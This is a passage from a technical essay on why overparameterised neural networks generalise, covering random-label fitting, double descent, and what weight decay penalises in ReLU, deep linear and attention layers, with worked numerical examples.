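| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

All four networks reached 100% training accuracy with the true labels. The networks can thus fit both true and random labels, but only the true ones lead to good predictions. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. Even on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, a network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels.

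The last row is closest to the networks of 2014. Its generalisation gap on the true labels is almost 50 percentage points, so a network can have a large gap even if widening it does not increase overfitting. The 2014 finding is about how test error changes with width, and it does not imply that the error is low.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and only 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n distinct examples with d inputs.

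1. Choose a direction along which the n examples all fall at different positions, and let every hidden unit use that same direction.
2. Give each unit its own threshold, placed just before one of the examples, so that the unit outputs zero for every earlier example.
3. Set the outgoing weights from left to right. Each new unit corrects the output for its own example without changing the output for any earlier one.

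For 50,000 images of 100 pixels, this takes 100,100 weights.

These results rule out the idea that a hidden bias restricts gradient descent to simple functions, because the same method with the same settings also fits pure noise. The bias would have to be soft, giving a simple solution when the labels have a pattern and a complicated one when they don't. A norm could provide such a bias if networks need larger weights to fit random labels, which Neyshabur and colleagues tested in 2017.

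Explicit regularisation does not explain the difference between true and random labels either. On ImageNet, a network trained without weight decay, dropout (which switches off random units during training) or random changes to the images reached 59.80% test accuracy, compared with 77.84% when all three were used. This is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Most of the CIFAR-10 networks still fit random labels when trained with weight decay.

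Zhang and colleagues were sceptical about norms too. They fitted MNIST with a linear model on a large set of fixed features and chose the perfect fit with the smallest norm. The norm was about 220 and the test error 1.2%. When they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 but the error fell to 0.6%. This is good evidence against comparing raw norms across models. It is weaker evidence about whether the norm separates good fits from bad ones on the same features, because preprocessing changes the features and therefore the scale of the weights.

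### Double descent

The claim that test error keeps falling with width also needed correcting. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images. As they added units, test error fell, rose to a peak and then fell again, a pattern they called double descent. The peak came where the number of weights was about the number of images times the number of classes, or 40,000, which takes about 50 hidden units when each image has 784 pixels.

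Near this point the network can barely fit the training data and needs extreme weights to do so. Suppose a linear model must output 1 for a single example. If its only feature has the value 0.1, the weight must be 10, which also multiplies any noise in the feature by 10. With a second feature of value 1, the perfect fit with the smallest norm has weights of about 0.1 and 0.99, and its norm is about 1.

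Belkin and colleagues could check this account directly in networks with random, fixed hidden units, where training sets only the output weights. They computed the smallest-norm weights that fit the training data perfectly. When they fitted ten data points with 40 random ReLUs, the norm of the output weights, adjusted for the number of units, was about 695. With 4,000 units it was about 159, and the fitted curve looked much smoother. In a similar model on 10,000 MNIST images, the norm and the test error peaked together and then fell, and the infinitely wide version performed better than every finite one.

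This is the strongest support for the idea of an infinite network limited by its norm, but the model differs slightly from the one Neyshabur and colleagues proposed. They noted in 2014 that an infinite network with a squared penalty on its output weights alone amounts to a linear method with fixed features, whereas in their proposal training also chooses the features. For fully trained networks, Belkin and colleagues wrote only that their results were compatible with a bias towards small norms.

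The 2014 experiments may have missed a peak in test error. Belkin and colleagues warn that the peak is narrow, so trying only a few widths can give the false impression that larger networks are always better. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) also notes that finding it can take dense sampling of model sizes. A peak in the 2014 experiments could also lie at a very different width because the loss was different. Belkin and colleagues used squared error, which requires the network to match ten target numbers for each image. The 2014 loss required only that the correct label's score lead the others by enough, and 3,520 weights were enough to classify 50,000 images without error.

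How common double descent is depends on the setting. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found it in a variety of modern networks, and also when they increased training time at a fixed network size. OpenAI's summary of that work, *Deep double descent*, adds that the peak in test error appears when researchers use neither early stopping nor regularisation. In *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024), the peak on CIFAR-10 grew when 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that studies of how language models improve with size generally do not show double descent.

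Double descent mainly limits where the 2014 argument applies. Network size matters up to the point where a network can just fit its data, and the finding that extra units do no harm holds for networks well beyond that point.

### Is any of this special to deep learning?

*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) documents reports of double descent in simple linear classifiers from decades before it became a topic in deep learning. Wilson argues that the other puzzling behaviour of deep networks also appears in simpler or older models. He fits data with a polynomial of order 150, penalising higher-order terms more heavily. The polynomial gives a simple curve when the data are simple, yet it can also fit pure noise exactly. He also reproduces the experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels using a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, which fits the wrong labels and still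 predicts reasonably well.

This supports the part of the 2014 argument about size, because it shows that a model with almost unlimited freedom can still predict well if it has a soft preference for simple solutions. Wilson disagrees about where the preference comes from. He argues that good solutions vastly outnumber bad ones in large networks, so the optimisation method need not supply any bias. He cites a 2022 experiment in which Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random until they found some with a low training loss. The resulting networks predicted about as well as trained ones.

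Random guessing is far too slow for large networks, so this test leaves out most networks used in practice. But its results directly contradict the claim that nearly all perfect fits overfit badly. *Deep lifts* (2026) adds theoretical support by showing that, in deep ReLU networks, large regions of weights that fit the data behave like the weights of smaller networks.

Wilson also prefers a different measure of simplicity, the size of the file that stores the trained network after compression. If a network's error can only lie between 0 and 1 and the file takes C bits, its generalisation gap is, with high probability, at most about

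√(C ln 2 / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples and the formula leaves out some small terms. A network that compresses to 5,000 bits after training on 50,000 examples has a gap of at most about 19 percentage points, however many weights it has. Wilson cites a bound of this kind that limits the test error of a network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10 to 16.6%. He adds that larger networks often compress to smaller files than smaller networks do. Compressed size can therefore fall with width just as a norm can, and the 2014 experiments cannot tell the two apart.

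Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, doubt that either measure explains generalisation yet. Classical theory links good generalisation to the simplicity of a class of models, and they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single model. Norm-based bounds use the trained network's norm to pick out a class. Compression-based bounds depend on a code chosen before seeing the data and are tight only if that code happens to suit the data. Calling a low-norm network simple does not show that it will predict well, and rescaling a ReLU unit's weights can change the norm without changing the function the network computes.

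Neyshabur and colleagues had already accepted part of this, since they required that a good bias capture reality, which no theorem about capacity can establish.

Sterkenburg and colleagues also point out that label noise limits how useful any capacity bound can be. A network that fits every noisy training label has zero training error, but its test error on equally noisy labels cannot be lower than the noise level, so the gap between the two is at least that large no matter how much data one collects. With 5% of the labels changed at random, as in the 2014 experiment, the gap is at least 5 percentage points, and a bound could still be useful. If half the labels in a ten-class problem are random, the gap is at least 45 points, and a bound on it gives very little information about how well the network has learned the true pattern.

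## What does weight decay penalise in a nonlinear or deep network?

The 2014 analogy started from a network with two weight matrices and no ReLU, where weight decay amounts to a trace norm penalty on the product of the two matrices. Most networks in use have ReLUs or similar nonlinearities between layers, and many have dozens of layers. A ReLU network can compute the same function with many different weights, so to find out what weight decay favours in these networks, we have to compare functions instead of weights.

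Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, define the representation cost of a function as the smallest penalty among all the weights that compute it. Minimising the loss plus weight decay over the weights is then equivalent to minimising the loss plus the representation cost over functions. In a linear network with one hidden layer, the representation cost is the trace norm.

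### One hidden layer of ReLUs

Neyshabur and colleagues worked out the cost for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and a single output. Hidden unit h has a list of incoming weights u_h and one outgoing weight v_h, and the network computes

f(x) = v₁φ(u₁·x) + … + v_H φ(u_H·x)

For each unit, weight decay adds ½(‖u_h‖² + v_h²) times the penalty strength, where ‖u_h‖ is the length of u_h, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that this penalty is equivalent to penalising |v₁| + … + |v_H|, the sum of the absolute output weights, with every u_h limited to length at most 1.

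1. As in the proof for linear networks, ½(a² + b²) ≥ ab, with equality when a = b (the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means). So unit h adds at least ‖u_h‖ × |v_h| to the penalty.
2. Multiplying u_h by a positive number c and dividing v_h by c changes neither the function nor the product ‖u_h‖ × |v_h|. If we choose c so that the two sizes are equal, the penalty for the unit falls to exactly this product.
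3. We can also choose c so that u_h has length 1. The product is then |v_h|, and the sum over all units is the sum of the absolute output weights.

Suppose a unit has incoming weights of length 4 and an outgoing weight of 1. Its penalty is ½(16 + 1) = 8.5. If we halve the incoming weights and double the outgoing one, both have size 2 and the penalty falls to 4, the lowest any such rescaling can give. If we instead rescale the incoming weights to length 1, the outgoing weight becomes 4, which equals that minimum penalty.

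The proof works for any activation function that allows this rescaling, which rules out S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2024) gives the formula for when weight decay also acts on the constants. Each unit's constant then counts towards its incoming length, and the output constant adds half its square to the penalty.

The theorem shows that weight decay acts as a penalty on absolute values. Like the trace norm, such a penalty pushes small values towards zero as strongly as large ones, so weight decay tends to remove some hidden units altogether as well as shrinking the weights.

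### Convex neural networks

The second form of the penalty had already appeared in 2005, when Bengio and colleagues proposed "convex neural networks". The hidden layer of such a network contains every possible unit with incoming weights of length at most 1, which makes infinitely many units. Training chooses only the output weights, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of these weights. The predictions are linear in the output weights and the penalty is convex, so with a convex loss the whole problem is convex.

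A finite network can match this infinite one because there are only n training examples. Each hidden unit's outputs on those examples form a point in n-dimensional space. If we also allow the negative of each point, we can take all the output weights to be positive. The network's predictions on the training set are then a weighted average of these points, multiplied by the sum of the output weights.

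By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in n-dimensional space is also a weighted average of at most n + 1 of them. With two training examples, the space is a plane, and any point inside a polygon lies in a triangle formed by three of its corners. So on n training examples, n + 1 units can reproduce the predictions of any number of units without a larger penalty.

A network with weight decay and more hidden units than training examples therefore has the same best solution as the convex network. For 50,000 images, 50,001 units are enough, and adding more cannot lower the penalised loss. This gives a precise form to the 2014 idea of an infinite network limited only by its norm, provided that weight decay penalises the right norm.

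The problem is convex but still hard to solve, because it has infinitely many output weights. An algorithm can add one unit at a time, but it must then find the ReLU that best fits the remaining errors. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) point out in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* that this search is itself hard. The theorem also describes only the best solution of the penalised problem, and doesn't guarantee that gradient descent on an ordinary network reaches it.

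### Why this is not a trace norm

The trace norm, a sum of singular values, differs from the ReLU penalty, a sum of output weights. With a single output, the product of the two weight matrices is one row, v₁u₁ + … + v_H u_H, and its only nonzero singular value is its length. The trace norm is therefore ‖v₁u₁ + … + v_H u_H‖, while the ReLU penalty adds the lengths of the separate terms, ‖v₁u₁‖ + … + ‖v_H u_H‖.

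In a nonlinear network, the weight decay penalty can be positive even when the product of the weight matrices has a trace norm of zero. The function |x| equals φ(x) + φ(−x), so two hidden units can compute it with incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights of 1. The product of the weight matrices is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so its trace norm is 0, but the weight decay penalty is ½(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. No other weights that compute |x| give a smaller penalty, because without bias terms every unit is a multiple of φ(x) or φ(−x), and |x| needs one of each.

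If we change the second outgoing weight to −1, the network computes φ(x) − φ(−x), which is x. The product is now 2 and the penalty is still 2, whereas a linear network can compute x with one unit at a penalty of 1. So the product of the weight matrices is no longer the matrix of the function, even when the function is linear, and a penalty on the product's trace norm would be the same for |x| as for the zero function.

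Linear hidden units allow changes that ReLUs do not. In a linear network with W = VUᵀ, we can replace V by VR and U by UR for any rotation R, and the product stays the same because RRᵀ is the identity matrix. Suppose one linear unit reads x₁, another reads x₂, and the output adds them. The penalty is 2. Rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees gives one unit that reads a multiple of x₁ + x₂ and another that contributes nothing to the output. After balancing each unit's input and output weights, the penalty falls to √2, or about 1.41.

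With ReLUs, the two units cannot merge. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) is 1, while φ(x₁ + x₂) is 0. The ReLU acts on each hidden value separately, so in general we can only rescale units by positive numbers and reorder them. The penalty for φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) stays at 2.

When a network has several outputs, the penalty becomes the sum over hidden units of the length of each unit's outgoing weight vector, again with incoming weight vectors of length 1. Statisticians call this the group lasso. Neyshabur and colleagues note that with linear units it is equivalent to the trace norm. With ReLUs, it is still convex as a penalty on functions, and extra width still never raises it. But it adds up the contributions of individual ReLUs, so a function that needs many ReLUs can have a large penalty even if the product of its weight matrices has rank 1.

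### Depth without ReLUs

Depth changes the penalty even in a linear network. Suppose L layers, each with a single weight, multiply to give s. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means for L numbers, the sum of the squared weights is at least L × s^(2/L), and it equals this when every weight is s^(1/L). The same holds for each singular value of a matrix. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, state the general theorem, which comes from earlier work by Dai, Karzand and Srebro:

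smallest sum of squared weights = L × (σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …)

σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of the matrix that the whole network computes. The theorem assumes that every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output. For L = 2 the formula gives twice the trace norm, because it omits the factor of ½ in the earlier identity. For larger L it is a Schatten quasi-norm with p = 2/L, raised to the power p and multiplied by L. Ledent and colleagues use such quasi-norms in capacity bounds.

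With four layers, the penalty for a matrix with singular values 5 and 0 is 4 × √5, or about 8.9. For a matrix with singular values 2 and 2, it is 4 × (√2 + √2), or about 11.3. Weight decay therefore penalises the first matrix less, although its trace norm is 5 and the second's is 4. The table divides the penalty by the number of layers.

| Layers | Cost per layer, singular values 5 and 0 | Cost per layer, singular values 2 and 2 |
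|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 2.92 | 3.17 |
| 4 | 2.24 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 1.03 | 2.03 |

The preference has already switched at three layers, and with 100 layers the cost per layer nearly equals the rank. Small singular values also add more to this cost as depth grows. A singular value of 0.01 adds 0.01 with two layers, 0.1 with four and 0.91 with 100. Weight decay in a deep linear network therefore favours low rank more strongly than the trace norm does. This makes it a poor fit for data with many weak factors, where the trace norm had an advantage over a cap on rank.

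Depth also removes the convexity that made the trace norm easy to work with. The diagonal matrices with entries (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a penalty of 1 per layer at any depth. Their average, with entries (½, ½), also has a penalty of 1 per layer in a two-layer network, but about 1.41 in a four-layer network.

Weight decay can trap training at zero. Suppose each of the L layers has one weight and all the weights equal w, so the network multiplies its input by w^L. When w is small, moving it away from zero improves the fit in proportion to w^L and raises the penalty in proportion to w². With two layers these grow at the same rate, so a strong enough pattern in the data outweighs the penalty. With four layers and w = 0.1, w⁴ is 0.0001 and w² is 0.01. However strong the pattern, the penalty outweighs it when w is close enough to zero, and the network then never learns the pattern.

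### Deep ReLU networks

For deep networks with ReLUs no formula as simple as a sum over singular values exists. In a network without constants, the closest equivalent comes from rescaling whole layers in the same way as single units. Neyshabur and colleagues showed in 2015 that after the best rescaling, the sum of squared weights in d layers is

d × (‖W₁‖_F × … × ‖W_d‖_F)^(2/d)

For example, three layers with Frobenius norms of 1, 2 and 4 have a sum of squares of 21. Rescaling them to 2, 2 and 2 lowers this to 12, which is 3 × 8^(2/3), where 8 is the product of the norms. The representation cost is the smallest value of this expression over all weights that compute the function, and it does not involve the trace norms of the individual layers. Weight decay in a deep ReLU network therefore favours functions that the network can compute with a small product of Frobenius norms.

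The same paper proved that functions with a cost below a given limit form a convex set when the network has two layers of weights. Its condition for convexity fails for weight decay in deeper networks, but that left open whether the sets are nonconvex. Ongie and Parhi proved that they are nonconvex for networks with more than two layers of weights, at least two inputs and at least two outputs, on a set of inputs with a nonempty interior (not just a line in the plane, for example). Averaging two functions can then give one with a higher cost than either.

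The cost also behaves like the Schatten quantities of linear networks. With three layers, doubling all the weights multiplies the output by eight but the sum of squares by only four. In general, with L layers, the cost grows as the power 2/L of the output's scale, so the cost raised to the power L/2 grows in proportion to the output. Ongie and Parhi prove that this rescaled cost is a quasi-seminorm, which is like a quasi-norm except that it can be zero for nonzero functions. Their results apply to the best solution under an explicit penalty, regardless of the training method.

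A network with three layers of weights can represent some functions with a small weight norm that a two-layer network cannot represent with any finite norm, even with unlimited width. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* also shows that any function two layers can represent with a small norm needs only a small norm with three, because a pair of opposed ReLUs, φ(x) − φ(−x), can pass each value through the extra layer.

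### Bottleneck rank

In linear networks, the minimum weight decay penalty per layer approaches the rank as depth grows. Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, asked what it approaches in nonlinear networks, and gave two ways to define rank for a nonlinear function. The first, the Jacobian rank, is the highest rank of the function's Jacobian at any point. The Jacobian is the matrix that shows how much each output changes with each input near a given point. The second, the bottleneck rank, is the smallest k for which we can compute the function by reducing the input to k numbers and then computing the output from those numbers alone.

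For a linear function, the Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank both equal the ordinary rank, but in general the bottleneck rank can be higher. Suppose a function pushes every point of a square ring onto the ring's inner edge. Near any point the output moves along a line, so the Jacobian rank is 1. But the inner edge is a closed loop, and no single number can label its points without a jump somewhere, so the bottleneck rank is 2.

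Jacot proved that as the number of layers goes to infinity, the cost per layer ends up between the two ranks:

Jacobian rank ≤ limit of (cost / L) ≤ bottleneck rank

The upper bound comes from constructing a network. A function with bottleneck rank 2 needs some layers to compute the two numbers and some to turn them into the output. The other layers can pass the two numbers along unchanged, since a ReLU does not alter positive numbers and adding a constant can make them positive. Each of these layers needs only two weights of 1, so it adds 2 to the sum of squares. If 980 of 1,000 layers pass the numbers along, they add 1,960 in total, or 1.96 per layer when averaged over all 1,000. The other 20 layers contribute less to the per-layer average as depth grows.

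The theorem covers fully connected networks that are wide enough, with ReLUs or similar activation functions, on a bounded set of inputs. It applies to functions made of finitely many linear pieces, which are the functions such networks can compute. Jacot conjectured that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) found the same two bounds for infinitely deep residual networks as the regularisation parameter goes to zero. In a residual network, each layer adds a correction to its input.

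A bias towards low bottleneck rank is much less useful than a bias towards low matrix rank. A matrix of rank 1 cannot fit most tables of ratings, but a function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite training set. It can project the examples onto a line and then fit a curve through the required outputs, as in the small network that Zhang and colleagues used to fit arbitrary labels. Limiting the bottleneck rank to 1 therefore does not stop a network from fitting random labels, so it does not meet the requirement that a good bias should have small capacity.

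Jacot accepts that a very deep network at the best solution of the penalised problem will be close to rank 1 even if the true function has a higher rank, but he argues that moderate depths avoid this. If the true rank is k and the network has L layers, the cost per layer of the best solution is at most 1 + C_N/L and also at most k + C/L. C does not depend on the number of training examples N, but C_N grows without limit as N does, because a curve through more and more points on a line has to become steeper. If k = 2, C_N = 1,000 and C = 50, the first bound is lower only above 950 layers. Below that, the bounds suggest that the network can recover the true rank, though comparing two upper bounds does not prove it.

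### Dropout in linear networks

The trace norm itself returns in some settings where the relevant part of the network is linear. One of them involves no weight decay at all. Dropout scales up the hidden units that it leaves switched on, so the average output does not change but the output varies from step to step. Squared error penalises this variation. In a linear network with one hidden layer, and inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the extra penalty is

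((1 − θ)/θ) × (‖u₁‖²‖v₁‖² + … + ‖u_H‖²‖v_H‖²)

where θ is the probability of keeping a unit and v_h is now the list of a unit's outgoing weights. With θ = ½ the factor in front is 1.

A network with two hidden units can represent the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1 by assigning one singular value to each unit, which gives a penalty of 9 + 1 = 10. If we rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees so that the two units contribute equally, each has ‖u_h‖ × ‖v_h‖ = 2, and the penalty falls to 4 + 4 = 8. This is the lowest possible value, and it equals the squared trace norm, 16, divided by the number of units. Equal contributions always minimise the penalty in such a network, because squaring penalises one large contribution more than several medium ones with the same total. The minimum is divided by the width, so the penalty weakens as the network gets wider, unlike the penalty from weight decay.

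Mianjy and Arora (2019), in *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization*, extended this to linear networks of any depth with squared loss. They proved that the convex envelope of the dropout penalty (the largest convex function that never exceeds it) is proportional to the squared trace norm of the matrix the network computes. The penalty equals its envelope only if all paths through the hidden units contribute equally. This is always possible with one hidden layer, but they could not show that it is possible for every matrix that a deeper network can compute.

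They could, however, solve the deep case when the target matrix's largest singular value, σ₁, is far enough above the second, σ₂. Let ν be the combined strength of the penalty, which rises with the dropout rate and the depth and falls with the width. The condition is σ₁ − σ₂ ≥ σ₂/ν, and the solution lowers every singular value by νσ₁/(1 + ν), stopping at zero. For example, if ν = 1 and the target's singular values are 3 and 1, the condition holds and the solution's singular values are 1.5 and 0.

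A little algebra shows that whenever the condition holds, the second singular value is no larger than the amount subtracted, so the solution has rank 1. All Schatten norms are equal for a matrix of rank 1. The exact result for deep networks is therefore evidence of a bias towards low rank, but it is little evidence of how dropout treats a solution with several factors.

### Attention layers

The most important practical case is the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, and its attention layers pass information between tokens. For two tokens x and y, a part of the layer called a head computes a score xᵀW_KᵀW_Q y, in which the key matrix W_K and the query matrix W_Q multiply each other directly. The value and projection matrices, which determine what information passes between tokens,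 also multiply each other directly.

There is no ReLU between the two matrices in each pair, so we can rotate them together as in a linear network. This holds however nonlinear the rest of the transformer is, because the loss depends on each pair only through its product. For a fixed product, the smallest weight decay penalty on a pair is the trace norm of that product.

Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, proved that this is true of every local minimum, not only of the best solution. If the loss is differentiable and the pair's matrices A and B have at least as many rows as columns, then (A, B) is a local minimum with weight decay exactly when AᵀA = BᵀB and ABᵀ is a local minimum of the loss with a trace norm penalty, among matrices whose rank is at most the number of columns of A.

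They also showed that the two penalties converge during training. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product ABᵀ. With infinitely small gradient descent steps, A changes at the rate −GB − λA and B at the rate −GᵀA − λB. In the rate of change of AᵀA − BᵀB, the terms with G cancel, leaving −2λ(AᵀA − BᵀB). The imbalance between the matrices therefore shrinks exponentially, whatever the data. If the weights stay bounded, the gap between the weight decay penalty and the trace norm also shrinks exponentially.

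The imbalance shrinks exponentially, but this can still be slow. With a penalty strength of 0.1 and a step size of 0.001, 10,000 steps of plain gradient descent reduce it to about 14% of its starting value. The proof does not cover AdamW, the usual method for training transformers, which rescales each weight's gradient separately and applies weight decay as a separate step. For AdamW, Kobayashi and colleagues give experiments and an argument that relies on simplifying assumptions.

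Rank in those experiments was the share of singular values needed to make up 95% of their total. In language models with 125 million parameters, stronger weight decay on the attention matrices lowered the rank, and the common strength of 0.1 already reduced it noticeably. The effect on prediction was small. The table shows test perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

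| Weight decay on feed-forward layers | None on attention | 0.1 on attention | 0.25 on attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

A moderate penalty on attention helped slightly, and a stronger one helped less. Weight decay helped more on the feed-forward layers, where nonlinear units prevent the trace norm identity from applying. So the trace norm effect is real in these models, but it accounts for little of the benefit of weight decay.

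Kobayashi and colleagues also examined LLaMA 2, Meta's pretrained language model with 7 billion parameters. In its attention layers, the weight decay penalty and the trace norm were almost equal. This shows that the pairs of matrices are balanced, as the theory predicts, though balanced matrices can still have a high rank.

A larger test suggests that they often do. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different strengths of weight decay. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the standard strength of 0.1 left the attention products near full rank, unlike in the 2024 result. A strength of 1.0 cut the rank of the key-query product roughly in half but left the value-projection product close to full rank. In another family of models, the rank of the value-projection product barely changed at strengths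 up to 1.0, then collapsed at higher strengths, along with performance.

Models trained with more than the standard weight decay did better after fine-tuning on specific tasks, even when they had been slightly worse at predicting text before it. Han and colleagues conjecture that the lower rank of the key-query product keeps a model from fitting noise. But stronger weight decay also reduced overfitting and made the models' internal representations easier to separate with a linear classifier, so the experiments cannot isolate the contribution of rank.

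The clearest evidence that the trace norm penalty can help an attention layer comes from a simplified model. In *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025) studied one attention head whose key and query matrices are the same matrix W, so the scores depend on S = WWᵀ. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared entries of W, which equals the trace of S. Because S has no negative eigenvalues, this is also its trace norm. They found that the eigenvalues of the trained S are those of the true matrix plus noise, each lowered by a fixed amount, set to zero if that would make it negative, and then rescaled. Apart from the rescaling, this is the soft-thresholding that the trace norm produces in matrix completion.

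They then compared this with training S directly under a squared Frobenius penalty, using the best penalty strength for each method. When the true matrix's rank was 5% of its size, the factored version had a lower test error at every training set size. For a d by d matrix of very low rank r, the factored version needs on the order of d × r examples, while the direct version needs on the order of d². With d = 1,000 and r = 10, that is 10,000 against a million, ignoring constants. Part of the advantage may instead come from the factored version being unable to produce negative eigenvalues, which the direct version can.

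These results assume random Gaussian inputs, very large matrices and a target that the model can represent. Boncoraglio and colleagues present them as claims with a sketch of a proof, and simulations agree with them closely. The results show that the trace norm is a good bias for an attention layer if the pattern it has to learn has low rank, as in matrix completion. They don't show that the patterns in real text have low rank, and the nearly full-rank products that Han and colleagues found at the standard weight decay are no evidence that they do.

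Li and Huang obtain a similar effect in the last layer of a classifier. In their idealised model, where weight decay acts directly on freely adjustable features, the features in any stable solution have rank no higher than the number of outputs, which is 10 for a network that recognises digits. In a real network, weight decay acts on the weights that produce the features, so the result carries over only to the extent that penalising those weights has the same effect as penalising the features.

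## Can limits on weight norms bound the capacity of a deep network?

Weight decay in a deep ReLU network favours functions that the network can compute with a small product of Frobenius norms. This bias can help explain generalisation only if those functions have limited capacity. In their 2015 paper, Neyshabur and colleagues worked out which limits on the weights keep capacity finite however wide the network is. Earlier guarantees of this kind for deep networks covered only limits on the sum of absolute weights entering each unit.

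### Group norms

The 2015 theorems cover a family of norms with two parameters, p and q. We first take the p-norm of each unit's incoming weights by raising their absolute values to the power p, adding them, and taking the p-th root. We then take the q-norm of the results across each layer. When q = ∞, this is the largest value in the layer, so the limit applies to each unit separately.

Suppose a layer has two units, with incoming weights (3, 4) and (0, 5). With p = 2, each unit has a norm of 5. The layer's norm is then √50, or about 7.07, if q = 2, and 5 if q = ∞. The choice p = q = 2 gives the Frobenius norm.

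The measure for the whole network is the product of the layer norms. Consider fully connected ReLU networks with one output, d weight matrices, at most H units in each hidden layer, and a product no larger than P. Neyshabur and colleagues proved that the Rademacher complexity R of this class satisfies

R ≤ P × (2H^k)^(d−1) × R_linear, where k = max(0, 1 − 1/p − 1/q)

R_linear is the complexity of linear predictors whose weights have a p-norm of at most 1. For p = 2, m examples and inputs of length at most B, R_linear is at most B/√m. When 1/p + 1/q is at least 1, the exponent k is zero and the bound does not depend on the width.

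| What the limit applies to | p | q | 1/p + 1/q | Does the bound grow with width? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all squared weights (weight decay) | 2 | 2 | 1 | No |
| Sum of all absolute weights | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Sum of absolute weights into each unit | 1 | ∞ | 1 | No |
| Length of the weights into each unit | 2 | ∞ | ½ | Yes |
| Sum of the fourth powers of all weights | 4 | 4 | ½ | Yes |

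### The layer-by-layer proof

The proof removes one layer at a time. For weight decay it runs as follows.

1. Fix everything below the output weights. Multiply the last hidden layer's values on each example by that example's random sign, and add up the results to get a vector s. The output weights agree best with the signs when they point along s. If their length is at most c, the best agreement is c times the length of s, divided by m.
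2. Each entry of s belongs to one hidden unit, and it grows in proportion to the length of that unit's incoming weights. The squared length of s is therefore a weighted sum over units, in which the squared lengths of the incoming weights act as the weights. Since their total has a limit, the sum is largest when the single best unit gets the whole allowance. Extra units add nothing.
3. Remove the ReLU from that unit. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, and by a standard lemma such a function can at most double the complexity.
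4. What remains is a network with one output and one weight matrix fewer. After d − 1 rounds only a linear predictor is left.

Each round contributes one Frobenius norm and a factor of 2, which gives R ≤ 2^(d−1) × P × B/√m.

The condition on p and q comes from step 2. With a p-norm limit on the output weights, the best agreement depends on the p′-norm of s, where 1/p′ = 1 − 1/p. Suppose all H units are equally good and share a q-norm allowance c equally. Each unit gets c/H^(1/q), and the p′-norm of H such values is c × H^(1/p′ − 1/q). If the exponent is positive, sharing the allowance gives a larger norm than giving it all to one unit, and the complexity can grow with the width. The exponent is zero or negative exactly when 1/p + 1/q ≥ 1.

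### Where norm limits fail

When the condition fails, some norm limits do not limit capacity. One example is a limit on the length of each unit's incoming weights (p = 2, q = ∞). Suppose 10,000 copies of a unit replace the original, and a unit in the next layer averages them by giving each a weight of 1/10,000. The function stays the same, and so does the largest incoming length among the copies. But the averaging weights have a length of only 0.01, so the product of norms is 100 times smaller than with one copy and a weight of 1.

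Neyshabur and colleagues start from a small network that fits arbitrary labels with a margin of 1 and copy units in each further layer. With three or more weight matrices, a wide enough network can then fit any labels on any number of points with an arbitrarily small norm, so capacity is infinite at every norm limit. The construction fails under the Frobenius norm, because 10,000 copies of a unit have 100 times the Frobenius norm of one, which cancels the gain from copying.

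Weight decay meets the condition, but it limits the sum of squared weights, which allows a product of norms that can grow exponentially with the number of layers. If the squared Frobenius norm averages 4 per layer, the product can reach 1,024 with 10 layers and about a million with 20. A lower bound in the 2015 paper shows that the number of examples needed also grows exponentially with depth, even under the tighter limit on the sum of absolute weights.

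Weight decay limits the 2-norm of all the weights together, and beyond two layers it no longer gives a convex class of functions. For a limit on the p-norm, the paper's condition for convexity is that p be at least the number of layers, but capacity is independent of width only if p is at most 2. With three or more layers, no p meets both conditions.

Limiting the sum of the absolute values of the weights into each unit meets both at any depth. This is equivalent to limiting the path norm, which is found by multiplying the weights along each route from an input to the output and adding up the absolute values of the products. If one input feeds two hidden units with weights 2 and 3, and their outgoing weights are 4 and −1, the path norm is 8 + 3 = 11.

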